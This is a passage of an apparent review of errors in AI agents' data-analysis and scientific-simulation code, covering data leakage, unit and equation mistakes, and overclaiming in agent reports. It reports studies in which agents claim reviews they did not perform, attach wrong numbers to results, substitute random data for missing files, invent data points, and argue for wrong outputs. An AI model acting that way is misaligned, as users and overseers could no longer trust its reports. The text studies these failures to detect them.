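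In one case, the separate functions exposed a leak by causing an error. GPT-4.1-mini had to predict the air pressure in a ventilator at each moment of a breath. It joined the pressure readings to the training data and, for each moment, built new variables from the two previous readings. The benchmark then supplied new data without the pressure column, and the program stopped with a missing-column error. If the agent had tested the model on part of its own training data, which included the column, the code would have run and probably earned an excellent score, since pressure changes little from one moment to the next.

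Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (*SEMPIPES*, 2026) found leaks in published code from two existing agents, AIDE and CatDB. The programs combined the training and test data before scaling them or filling in missing values. The researchers link to three examples from each agent and describe their search as superficial, so their findings don't give a rate. They suspect that the models learned this practice from Kaggle, where competitors often combine the two files because they only need to do well on one known test set. Most benchmarks don't publish the code their agents write, which makes it hard to find out how common the problem is. Going by Roth's figures, this kind of leak probably inflates most scores only slightly.

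Nam and colleagues found the same error in MLE-STAR. One program filled in missing passenger ages with the median of the combined training and test data. Before a program runs, MLE-STAR's leakage checker uses a language model to extract the data preparation code, check it for leaks and rewrite it if it finds one. In this case, the checker changed the program to calculate the median from the training data alone. The paper doesn't measure how many leaks the checker misses.

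A language-model reviewer may miss many mistakes. Kumar and colleagues gave four language models 20 short programs, each containing a different common mistake. Every model found fewer than half of the mistakes, and the models did especially badly on errors early in the program that let test information into training. The study used only one program per mistake, and its models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a reviewer built on the same kind of model as the agent may also have learned the same bad habits from public code.

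### Detectors and libraries that reject leaks

A static analyser follows variables through a program. If `all_parcels` goes into a scaling function and the result is later split into `train` and `test`, the analyser can detect that the two sets influenced each other. Truong and colleagues built such a tool into a code editor. It detects overlapping rows, preprocessing before the split and repeated use of a test set. Roth reports 92.9% accuracy for the underlying method.

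The false alarms in ML2B show that a person needs to check the output of tools that flag leakage. Trofimova's team dismissed 114 flagged cases as false, most of them in training functions that never received the scoring data. If 4% of the programs remained flagged, roughly half of the alarms were false.

These tools can also suggest repairs, but only where the data already exist. If an agent preprocesses the data before splitting it, the editor tool moves the split to an earlier line. If an agent has reused its test set too many times, editing the code can't fix the problem. The tool inserts a call to a function named `load_test_data()`, and someone has to supply new data for it to load.

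An analyser has no information about when a column was recorded. In the parcel example, `failed_attempts` and `weight` are both numeric columns that pass through the program in the same way. Tracing variables therefore can't detect this kind of leakage, which has some of the largest measured effects.

Roth's alternative is a library, for Python and R, that refuses to run certain leaking calls. Its `split` function tags the rows as training, validation or test data. An agent can call `evaluate` on the validation rows as often as it likes, but it can call `assess` on the test rows only once:

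`final = ml.assess(best, test=s.test)`

A second call raises a `PartitionError`, even for a different model. The library also raises an error if the agent trains on test rows or on data that never went through `split`. A leak that would normally increase the score instead stops the program, which gives the agent useful execution feedback.

The protection covers only what happens inside the library and within one session. An agent can change the variables before it calls `split`, or start a new session and split the data again, which moves some of the old test rows into training. The library also can't detect a column that contains the answer under another name. Roth hasn't yet tested whether the library reduces leakage in code written by people or by language models.

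## Wrong units, settings and equations in scientific code

Simulations are often harder to test on fresh data than predictive models, because people simulate things they can't easily measure. The agent specifies the equations, materials and settings, and a solver (the program that does the calculation) computes the result. If the agent enters a wrong number, the error carries into the result.

### Three tasks for LAMMPS

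LAMMPS is a widely used molecular dynamics program. It simulates a material by calculating the forces on every atom and moving the atoms in tiny time steps, and users control it with scripts in its own command language. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) had eight models each write ten LAMMPS scripts for each of three tasks. The models wrote each script in one call without running it, so the main results describe first drafts, not what an agent could achieve with execution feedback.

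The first task was to keep a small aluminium crystal at 300 K, about room temperature. The second was to heat nickel steadily from 300 K to 2,500 K so that it melts. The third was to make one block of niobium hit another at 2 km/s.

Every script had to get through four stages:

- Software rewrites the script in a standard form, without comments and with numbers in place of variables.
- A parser checks each command against LAMMPS's grammar without running anything.
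- LAMMPS runs the script for ten time steps. If it fails, software replaces the commands for the forces between atoms with a dummy version that has no forces and tries again, which shows whether those commands were the only obstacle.
- A checklist compares the sizes, temperatures, durations and other settings with the request.

| Task | Passed the parser | Ran for ten steps | Fully correct as written |
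|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at 300 K | 76 of 80 | 67 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| Melting nickel | 69 of 80 | 57 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Niobium impact | 48 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 1 of 80 |

The third column includes scripts that ran only with the dummy forces. LAMMPS ran 11 of the niobium scripts as written. Ten were wrong, and GPT-5 wrote the correct one.

Experts applied the checklist by hand to the scripts from the five older models. Software applied it to the scripts from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which is less reliable because there are many correct ways to write a LAMMPS script. Nine of the 11 niobium scripts that ran came from these three models, so some of those scripts may have been better than their scores.

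### A projectile 100 times too fast

In the niobium task, models frequently gave the projectile's speed as `2000`. The request was for 2 km/s, which is 2,000 metres per second, so the number looks right. But these scripts needed LAMMPS's "metal" units, which measure distance in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and time in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). One ångström per picosecond is $10^{-10}/10^{-12} = 100$ metres per second, so

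$$2{,}000\ \text{m/s} = 20\ \text{Å/ps}$$

A script that sets the projectile's speed to `2000` fires it at 200 km/s, 100 times too fast. Because kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, the energy is 10,000 times too large. Each niobium atom carries about 19,000 electronvolts instead of about 1.9. Fewer than eight electronvolts are enough to pull an atom out of the metal.

LAMMPS accepts the number because 2,000 Å/ps is a valid speed, but the error may stop the run. At LAMMPS's default time step for these units, 0.001 picoseconds, an atom moves 2 Å per step instead of the correct 0.02 Å. Neighbouring atoms in niobium are only about 2.9 Å apart, so atoms can land almost on top of one another. The calculated forces then become enormous, and atoms fly out of the simulated box. LAMMPS typically stops with a message about lost atoms.

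That message describes a symptom, so an agent could shorten the time step and enlarge the box. The script might then run smoothly at 200 km/s.

Some scripts also set the crystal's lattice spacing to 1 Å, apparently as a placeholder. Aluminium's is about 4.05 Å, so the simulated crystal would be about 66 times too dense. Like the wrong speed, this error produces huge forces within a few steps, so it has a good chance of causing a visible failure.

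A simulation with the wrong duration, rate or size usually keeps running, because each step is still well behaved. The nickel task called for heating at 10 K per picosecond, so going from 300 K to 2,500 K should take 220 picoseconds, or 220,000 steps of 0.001 picoseconds. If a script doubles the time step and keeps the same number of steps, the nickel heats at half the requested rate. It still melts, and LAMMPS reports no problem. Holbrook and colleagues list wrong heating rates among the frequent errors in this task.

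A size error got past all the automated stages after they were packaged as a tool for Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each used the tool to write one script per task, and five of the six scripts were fully correct. In the sixth, Sonnet 4.6 multiplied the dimensions of the niobium system by the crystal spacing one time too many. LAMMPS can read lengths either in ångströms or as a number of crystal cells, so the larger numbers were also valid input. The error made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. An expert found the mistake in the script, but plotting the system or checking its thermodynamic output would also have revealed it.

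The five correct scripts are encouraging, but they don't show that the tool made them correct. Both models' first drafts had few errors for it to report, and there was only one attempt per task.

The ten-step run also cannot test the impact that the simulation is about, because at the right speed the projectile covers only 0.2 Å of a 15 Å gap in ten steps.

Some numbers look wrong but are correct. Opus 4.7 started the aluminium atoms at 600 K for a simulation at 300 K. Atoms in a perfect crystal start at their resting positions, and about half of their kinetic energy turns into potential energy as they begin to vibrate, so the temperature settles near 300 K. A rule requiring the two temperatures to match would have rejected this sensible choice. The hazard ratio per letter in the eye-disease study also looked wrong but was correct.

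### A gas speed that nobody recalculated

Large simulations are usually built in stages, and each stage uses numbers from the one before. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used agents to simulate a furnace for growing graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon. In the furnace, methane flows through a hot tube and leaves carbon on copper foil. The researcher used MOOSE, an open-source platform for simulating heat, flow, mechanics and combinations of them. The agents were Codex, first with GPT-5.4 and later with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

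In the third of six stages, GPT-5.4 set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second. The right value follows from the gas supply, which delivers 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute as measured at 273 K and normal atmospheric pressure. The pressure in the tube is 950 times lower and the gas enters at 300 K, so it takes up far more room. The tube's cross-section is 5.07 square centimetres, which gives

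$$v = \frac{100.5}{60 \times 5.07} \times 950 \times \frac{300}{273} \approx 345\ \text{cm/s}$$

or 3.45 metres per second. Putting the furnace temperature of 1,273 K into the same formula gives 14.6, which may be where the wrong value came from.

The researcher's test for this stage was whether the simulated gas moved twice as fast in the centre of the tube as on average, as it should in smooth flow through a round tube. But a wrong inlet speed of 14.6 gives 29.2 in the centre, so the ratio is still two. A test of a ratio can't detect an error that multiplies both speeds by the same factor. The wrong value remained for 13 more prompts, until the sixth stage. Chiang and He call this silent drift, meaning that an unchecked number or assumption passes from stage to stage because nothing in the process forces anyone to recheck it. The one-line calculation above would have exposed the error.

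Other wrong values in the project were just as hard to notice. One of the GPT models chose a rate constant for the carbon deposit that was 53 times too small, and the simulation produced an ordinary-looking picture in which almost no carbon landed on the foil. Opus 4.6 entered the molar mass of carbon as 12, its value in grams per mole, but the formula expected kilograms per mole, so the number was 1,000 times too large.

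### A wrong equation that looked like chemistry

Both agents also got an equation wrong. Let $\rho$ be the density of the gas, $\mathbf{u}$ its velocity and $Y$ the share of methane in it by mass. The flow carries methane at the rate $\rho\mathbf{u}Y$, but the agents picked a ready-made MOOSE component that leaves out the density:

$$\nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf{u}Y) \quad \text{became} \quad \nabla\cdot(\mathbf{u}Y)$$

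The shorter form works when the density is constant, but in the furnace the gas warms from 300 K to 1,273 K, so it expands and speeds up by a factor of about 4.2. In a tube with steady flow, no reactions and no diffusion, the correct equation keeps $\rho uY$ constant along the tube. The total mass flow $\rho u$ is also constant, so the methane share $Y$ doesn't change. The wrong equation keeps $uY$ constant, so when $u$ rises 4.2 times, $Y$ falls to 24% of its starting value even though nothing has used up the methane.

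In the real furnace, methane diffuses quickly and evens out most of this effect. Two simulation results looked like plausible chemistry. One showed a methane dip of less than 1%, but the dip was at the copper foil, where a real reaction would consume methane. In the other, a change to the model suppressed the flow term, and the methane share fell to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the tube.

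Switching off the reactions exposes the error. Without reactions, the methane share should be the same at both ends of the tube, and with the correct equation the difference was below 0.01%. The test takes little effort and any agent could run it, but someone has to know that the difference should be zero.

A later mistake was harder to find because the agent defended it. As carbon covers the copper foil, less bare copper remains for new carbon, so the deposition rate needs a factor $(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the covered fraction. Opus 4.6 left out this factor. After adding it, the agent inverted a formula for the gas density, and the calculated coverage reached 98.5% after half a second. Dividing the number of surface sites for carbon by the deposition rate gives an expected time on the order of 100 seconds, about 200 times longer.

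The solver converged, the covered fraction stayed between 0 and 1, and the simulation conserved mass almost perfectly. Mass conservation did not reveal the faults because a model can conserve mass and still move it far too fast. When the researcher questioned the result, Opus 4.6 argued that such fast coverage made sense for this type of reactor, and it gave more elaborate arguments with each challenge. Only a manual, term-by-term check of the equations revealed the faults.

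Giving the agents explicit rules from the literature, such as the correct transport equation, cut the number of prompts in the last stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. The faults in the coverage model occurred even with those rules. These results come from one researcher and one furnace, and the same researcher classified the failures, so the prompt counts are weak evidence of how often such errors happen elsewhere.

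### How a solver converges on another problem

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MooseBench, a set of 220 requests for MOOSE simulations in plain scientific language. Each request has an input file written by an expert as the reference answer.

A heated rod shows how an input file can go wrong without an error. The rod is one metre long, an electric current heats it evenly, and coolers keep both ends at 20 °C. Once the temperature $T$ has settled, it satisfies

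$$-k\,\frac{d^2T}{dx^2} = q$$

where $k$ is how well the rod conducts heat and $q$ is the heating per unit of volume. A MOOSE file lists the pieces of this problem as separate objects: one for conduction, one for heating and one for each cooled end. MOOSE adds up the contributions and searches for a temperature that balances them. When it finds one, the solver has converged.

With $k = 50$ and $q = 4{,}000$ in standard units, the middle of the rod is $q/8k = 10$ degrees warmer than the ends, so it reaches 30 °C. If the model omits the object for the right-hand end, MOOSE doesn't report the omission and treats that end as insulated. All the heat must then leave on the left, and the right-hand end becomes the hottest point, $q/2k = 40$ degrees above the cooled one. The solver converges on a smooth curve that peaks at 60 °C, which is the correct solution for a rod insulated at that end.

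Song and colleagues show five such changes to a single diffusion problem, including a missing source, a wrong starting state and a steady-state calculation in place of a time-dependent one. All five files ran to completion and produced plausible pictures.

They then checked files from several models against the expert references:

| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Passed every check | Not fully checkable | Violated the reference | Violations as a share of files that ran |
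|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 | 30% |

A file counted as running if MOOSE finished normally, started solving before any error, or went two seconds without reporting an error. This standard is lenient, but that doesn't explain the result, because most of the runnable files from the first three models also ran to completion, and 39% to 56% of the completed runs violated the reference.

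Nearly all the violations concerned the physics. The first three models produced 180 runnable files with a violation. Of these, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and some had both. Seven were wrong only in the size of the simulated region or the time span.

Unlike the other models, the two GPT-6 models first wrote down what they thought the request meant, and software then repaired some names and settings in their files. All the OpenAI models ran with reasoning switched off, and every file in the table is a first attempt, so GPT-6 Sol might do much better as an agent with time to think. Still, a newer model can write more files that run without writing fewer that are wrong. In the table, GPT-6 Sol produced runnable files for 31 more requests than GPT-5.4 did, and it also produced 31 more files with violations.

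### Whether the violations matter

A file can differ from the reference without changing the answer much. To find out how often that happens, Song and colleagues solved the first three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the reference solutions at fixed points. They measured the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{u}_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

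where $\mathbf{u}$ holds the computed values and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{ref}}$ the reference values. A result of zero everywhere has an error of 1, and a result with every sign reversed has an error of 2.

Of the 63 files with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 files that passed every check. The median error in the files with a violation was 1.93 times the size of the correct answer.

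The comparison covers only 120 of the 294 files, since many of the others failed, used a different region or time span, or had results that software couldn't match to the reference. One violation was a false alarm, because the file described a stretched bar with an equivalent equation that the checker didn't recognise. Two of the files that passed had the right equations but were off by about 100%, because both they and the references divided space too coarsely to capture a thin layer in the solution.

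### Reading equations off the code

The checker behind these figures reads the terms of the equation from the MOOSE file, using a table of which term each type of object adds. It does this without running a simulation or using a language model. For the rod, it would find a conduction term with coefficient 50, a heating term and a fixed temperature on the left. It would then compare this list with the one from the expert's file and report that the condition on the right is missing.

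Two files can describe the same physics in different ways, so the checker first puts both lists in a standard form. For instance, it combines two conduction terms with coefficients of 20 and 30 into one equivalent term with a coefficient of 50. It then marks each comparison as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A file can't get a clean pass if it contains an object that isn't in the table or a coefficient that the checker can't work out.

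Song and colleagues tested the checker by altering the expert files. They made 962 changes that should not change the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting a term in two, and the checker accepted all of them. A plain comparison of objects and values flagged 742. They also made 1,313 changes that alter the physics, such as doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The checker accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286, left nine unresolved and couldn't reconstruct an equation from the other 18.

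These results are strong, but they cover only the kinds of change the researchers thought of, in a part of MOOSE that the table covers. The checker doesn't check whether the grid is fine enough, and it flags a correct file that uses another system of units. It also depends on the references being correct, and an earlier revision corrected 38 reaction terms in 34 of the expert files.

### Feedback based on a misread request

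In everyday use, people have no expert file to compare the model's file with. Song and colleagues therefore had each model turn the request into a written specification, checked the model's file against it, and gave the model a list of the differences to repair. In a control condition, they only told the model to review its own file.

The list can do harm if the specification is wrong. Suppose the request says that coolers hold both ends of the rod at 20 °C and the file sets this correctly, but the model's specification says that the right-hand end is insulated. The checker reports the condition on the right as unexpected, and the model deletes it, which makes the file wrong.

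GPT-5.4 mini's final file was worse than its starting file in 35 cases, 28 of which followed this pattern. The pattern never occurred when the model simply reviewed its own file with the same faulty specification.

The researchers scored each file from 0 to 1 by how many checks against the expert reference it passed, giving important checks more weight. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.815 after reviewing its own work and 0.778 after the checker's feedback. Slightly more of its files ran after the feedback (143 compared with 138), so judging only by whether the code ran would have favored the lower-scoring set. GPT-6 Sol scored higher after the feedback, at 0.840 compared with 0.816.

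To confirm that the specifications were the problem, they corrected them step by step. With every correctable error fixed, GPT-5.4's average rose to 0.864 with the checker's feedback but only to 0.826 with self-review. The checker's feedback works well for turning a correct specification into correct code, and the remaining difficulty is getting the specification right.

### Smooth curves and meaningless measurements

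*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an agent system for astrophysics, by comparing its results with values astronomers have published. In 14 of the tasks, the agent had to call CAMB, a program that predicts the pattern of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. These runs used GPT-4o-mini, a very old model by now, so the failure rates are out of date, but the errors are still instructive.

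In one task, most runs left out the option `raw_cl=True`. CAMB describes the radiation by its strength $C_\ell$ at each angular scale $\ell$, and by default it returns a rescaled version that is convenient for plotting:

$$D_\ell = \frac{\ell(\ell+1)}{2\pi}\, C_\ell$$

The rescaled value is about 17 times the raw one at $\ell = 10$ and about 160,000 times at $\ell = 1{,}000$. The agent therefore saved a smooth curve with the right number of rows, but its values were wrong by a factor of around 100,000. In another task, it correctly computed an efficiency for each angular scale but then averaged them into one number, although the task called for the whole curve. In both cases, only a comparison with the reference curve showed the error.

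CMBAgent also had to estimate two properties of the universe from exploding stars: the share of dark energy, $\Omega_\Lambda$, and the current expansion rate, $H_0$. The observed brightness $m$ of such a star depends on its true brightness $M$ and its redshift $z$ roughly as

$$m = M - 5\log_{10}H_0 + g(z, \Omega_\Lambda)$$

where $g$ collects everything that changes with redshift. If $H_0$ were 10% higher, every star would shift by the same 0.21 units, and a slightly different $M$ would cancel the shift exactly. The stars alone therefore can't determine $H_0$ unless someone measures $M$ in another way.

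In all four completed runs, the agent got the dark-energy share right, at about 0.722 compared with a published 0.720. It also reported a value for the expansion rate, $H_0$, as if it were a measurement. According to Rawat and Flek, that value merely reflected the range of 50 to 90 that the agent had allowed in advance. They criticise the agent for treating $H_0$ as unknown without permission, which seems unfair, since they asked for it in their prompt. The fair criticism is that the agent didn't mention that the data couldn't determine $H_0$.

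In a third task, the agent had to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. Its five runs gave masses that differed by a factor of up to about 800, and three runs gave the dark matter an implausible shape. The agent never flagged its result as unphysical. Comparing repeated runs would have been enough to reveal a problem here, unlike in the eye-disease study, where most runs shared the same mistake.

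### Broken invariants

*AInsteinBench* (2025) gives agents 244 tasks that involve fixing bugs or adding features in six large scientific programs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most, 44.0%. The benchmark's review of failures lists patches that looked reasonable line by line but failed to keep the number of electrons in a molecule constant during a calculation, or broke a program's conventions for signs and order.

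In one task, a model had to program a formula for two black holes connected by a wormhole. The formula adds up contributions for every whole number $n$, positive and negative:

$$\psi = \sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{|\sinh(\mu n)|}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2+(z+\coth(\mu n))^2}}$$

At $n = 0$, the first fraction is infinite and the second is zero. Their product approaches 1 as $n$ approaches zero, because the denominators multiply to roughly $\sinh \times \coth = \cosh$, and $\cosh(0) = 1$. The model's code counted this term as 0. It also dropped the absolute value, so the terms for negative $n$ came out negative, which amounts to negative mass. These terms partly cancelled the positive ones instead of adding to them.

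The code ran, but the largest value in one part of the result was 2.26, compared with 80.18 in the stored reference result. Changing two lines fixed the error. A physicist could have noticed the negative masses without the reference, but the program does not reject them.

A patch can also pass all of a program's tests and be scientifically wrong. The chemistry program RDKit builds three-dimensional models of molecules and should reject geometrically impossible ones, but it was also rejecting some valid molecules with small, strained rings. The official fix relaxed one rule for those rings only. A language model's patch relaxed the limits for all molecules, for example from 0.50 to 0.20, and RDKit then built impossible molecules too. The tests checked that RDKit accepted valid molecules but not that it rejected impossible ones, so only an expert reading the patch found the problem.

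A benchmark can also reject code that gives the right answer. One model repaired a quantum-chemistry calculation so that it reached the correct energy to nine decimal places, but the benchmark marked it wrong because the test allowed only nine iterations and the repaired version needed about 16.

An agent that knows an invariant can use it to find missing physics. OpenMM, a molecular-dynamics program, was leaving out part of the energy of electrically charged systems. The energy shouldn't depend on $\alpha$, a setting that only determines how the program divides up the calculation. A model computed the energy of a single charged particle with $\alpha = 3$ and $\alpha = 4$, and found that the results differed by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole. It worked out the missing term,

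$$E = -\frac{Q^2}{8\varepsilon_0 V\alpha^2}$$

where $Q$ is the total charge, $V$ the volume of the simulated box and $\varepsilon_0$ a physical constant. With the term in place and a finer grid, the difference shrank to about 0.00002. The original tests had never compared two values of $\alpha$, so they couldn't have revealed the fault. Two ordinary runs did, because the model knew what to compare.

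### An omission copied from a paper

When an agent works from a published paper, an error may come from the paper itself. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used agents to add two test cases to TMAP8. This program simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion reactors, moves through materials.

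In the first case, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had to reproduce a published model of tritium escaping from a ceramic. Neutron damage creates traps for tritium in the ceramic. Heating repairs the damage and releases the tritium, so the equation for trapped tritium needs a term that subtracts the tritium released as traps disappear. The original paper had left this term out, and so did the agent. The simulation ran, but it kept too much tritium in the traps and barely responded to the repair.

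Comparing the code with the paper's equation would not have revealed the omission, because the two matched exactly. MooseBench's checker would also have missed it if the paper had been its specification. People found the omission through review and testing because they knew that healing the damage should release tritium.

In the second case, Codex with GPT-5.4 had to read experimental measurements off a published graph. It captured some of the complicated trends but skipped some points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. Bhave and colleagues eventually redid the work by hand. Invented points are a particular problem in a reference dataset because researchers usually check a simulation by how well it fits the measurements. If an agent invents a point and then adjusts the simulation to pass through it, the fit improves even though the simulation has become less accurate. Rerunning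 the simulation would not reveal the error, but plotting the extracted points over the original graph would.

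## Reports that claim more than the run showed

The agent that invented data points while reading a tritium graph expressed no doubt about them, and a false statement in a report doesn't raise an exception.

Overclaiming means reporting more than the executed work supports, about either the findings or the work itself. The parcel company's report could overclaim in four ways:

| What goes wrong | Sentence in the report | What the log contains |
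|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is stronger than the estimate | "The new sorting system cut delivery times" | A comparison of two averages |
| A number doesn't match the log | "The north averaged 3.1 days" | 3.1 days, but for the south |
| The agent didn't do the work | "We checked all twelve monthly files" | Commands that opened nine files |
| Made-up data replace missing data | "The results cover every depot" | A line that fills one depot's table with random numbers |

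*RIDAR* (2026), a system for auditing research agents, draws similar distinctions. It calls a result fabricated if there is no execution record for it, a report manipulated if the records contradict it, and a claim inflated if the records neither support nor contradict it. These labels apply whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

### Conclusions stronger than the estimate

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports that cite code or a paper for every statement. To test its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists didn't see the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

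Evaluators supported 85.5% of the statements in Kosmos's reports that were based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. These percentages are consistent with 11 supported interpretive statements out of 19, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

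In one run, Kosmos drew too strong a conclusion from a sound calculation. It analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also ruled out that they were making more from scratch. But the data contained only the amount of each chemical at one moment, which doesn't show how fast the brain was producing it.

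An agent can also extend a result to cases it never examined, which *ARIS* (2026), another auditing system, calls scope inflation. For example, it might find a pattern in one hospital's patients and describe it as a fact about the disease. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) describes people making similar mistakes, such as citing high turnout among registered voters as a sign of election irregularities.

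Kosmos dates from 2025, but newer models still have this problem. The expert review in DMAIC-Bench found it, and Claude Code gave slanted verdicts in one of the immigration studies.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, most of them from US national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra then compared each of the 135 new papers with the agent's code and logs. It failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's own 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. No papers from the other six models, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, passed.

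A paper fails if it misses even one criterion, and the result depends on the judge. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, and 12 passed, compared with six under the original judge.

In the original verdicts, papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of the checks on whether numbers could be traced to the records, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values. The mismatches were often small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

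To find out where the wrong numbers came from, people checked 211 reported results from a sample of the papers. They couldn't support 53, but 47 of those were real numbers from another experiment, measure or run. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, the share of unsupported numbers of this kind was about 81%. One agent reported the baseline method's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. Another gave 0.045 as its method's error, when it was the standard deviation from a different run.

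Automatically searching the agent's files for each reported value is almost useless for catching unsupported numbers. The search accepted 87% to 95% of them. Large result files contain so many decimals that 88% of deliberately altered values also matched a number in them.

### Work that the agent didn't do

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false claims about the work itself. Their September 2026 study asked agents to review a set of files in five scenarios:

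- turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs
- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure
- deciding whether a payments service was ready for release

They tested Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model did each review 20 times, except Gemini, which refused the three code reviews. The files always fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

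Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each scenario, which shows what a false claim could cost the user:

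| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread, claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unread, didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread, admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything, mostly because they hadn't read all the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The table combines scenarios of different difficulty, which may also affect the comparison. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were hard to spot, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

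In a separate experiment with the Claude and GPT models, requiring the agent to delegate work to subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

These tasks resemble data analysis in that the agent has to work through many files, the user sees mainly the final report, and the log records which files the agent opened. The claim "we checked all twelve monthly files" can be checked against the log in the same way.

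An analysis script can average a million rows without showing the model any of them, so the files the code loaded and the number of rows it kept measure coverage better than the amount of text that reached the model. Agents may also skip fewer files in data analysis, because a loop processes the twelfth file as easily as the first. They may be more likely to skip tedious work such as reading a long data manual or inspecting outliers by eye.

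Smyth and colleagues also made their scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks, and the 67.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often a data agent skips a file.

### Agent-written reports checked against their code

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that improve published machine-learning methods and describe the result in a report. The researchers started with 188 code repositories from one system, AutoSOTA, and dropped 92 that lacked the report, code, data or other files needed for an audit. Three Claude models flagged possible mismatches between report and code in the other 96, and three of the researchers verified them.

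They found at least one mismatch in 28 repositories (29%). A repository could have several:

| Type of mismatch | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Code does something substantially different from the described method | 10 |
| Test data or answers leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| Reported settings are missing from the code or differ from it | 4 |
| Described method is missing | 4 |
| Method is in the code but never runs | 1 |
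| Reported result is typed into the code | 1 |
| Made-up dataset | 0 |
| Other, such as undocumented settings | 6 |

One agent reported that a technique called propensity-feature augmentation had reduced an error from 0.1829 to 0.1539. The code used a different technique, so the result is not evidence that propensity-feature augmentation works.

Rerunning the code doesn't expose errors in a report's description of how the agent got its numbers. Reruns reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but in eight of those the description didn't match the code.

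Shen and colleagues also built ReAgent, an automatic auditor that runs on GPT-5.4. It reads the code for mismatches and then reruns the experiments. Its code-reading stage was right about 78.1% of the repositories, only 7.3 points better than the 70.8% it would have scored by calling every repository consistent. Working back from the published scores gives 39 flagged repositories, of which 23 had a real mismatch and 16 were false alarms.

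### Made-up data that let the code run

Suppose the file for the north region is missing. An agent can write code that handles this without stopping:

`try: parcels = load("north.csv")`
`except FileNotFoundError: parcels = random_parcels(1000)`

The second line catches the exception and replaces the data with random numbers. This turns a non-delivery into a silent error unless the agent discloses the substitution. *VeriLoop* (2026) points out that such a script would pass a check that the output files exist.

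*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that older agents often reported more than their runs showed. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given ten machine-learning research tasks, and a judge model found that the results of eight rested on synthetic or placeholder data. The agent typically made up results after its experiments had failed to run, even when instructed not to. Human reviewers caught some cases from the numbers alone, such as a random-guessing method that scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5.

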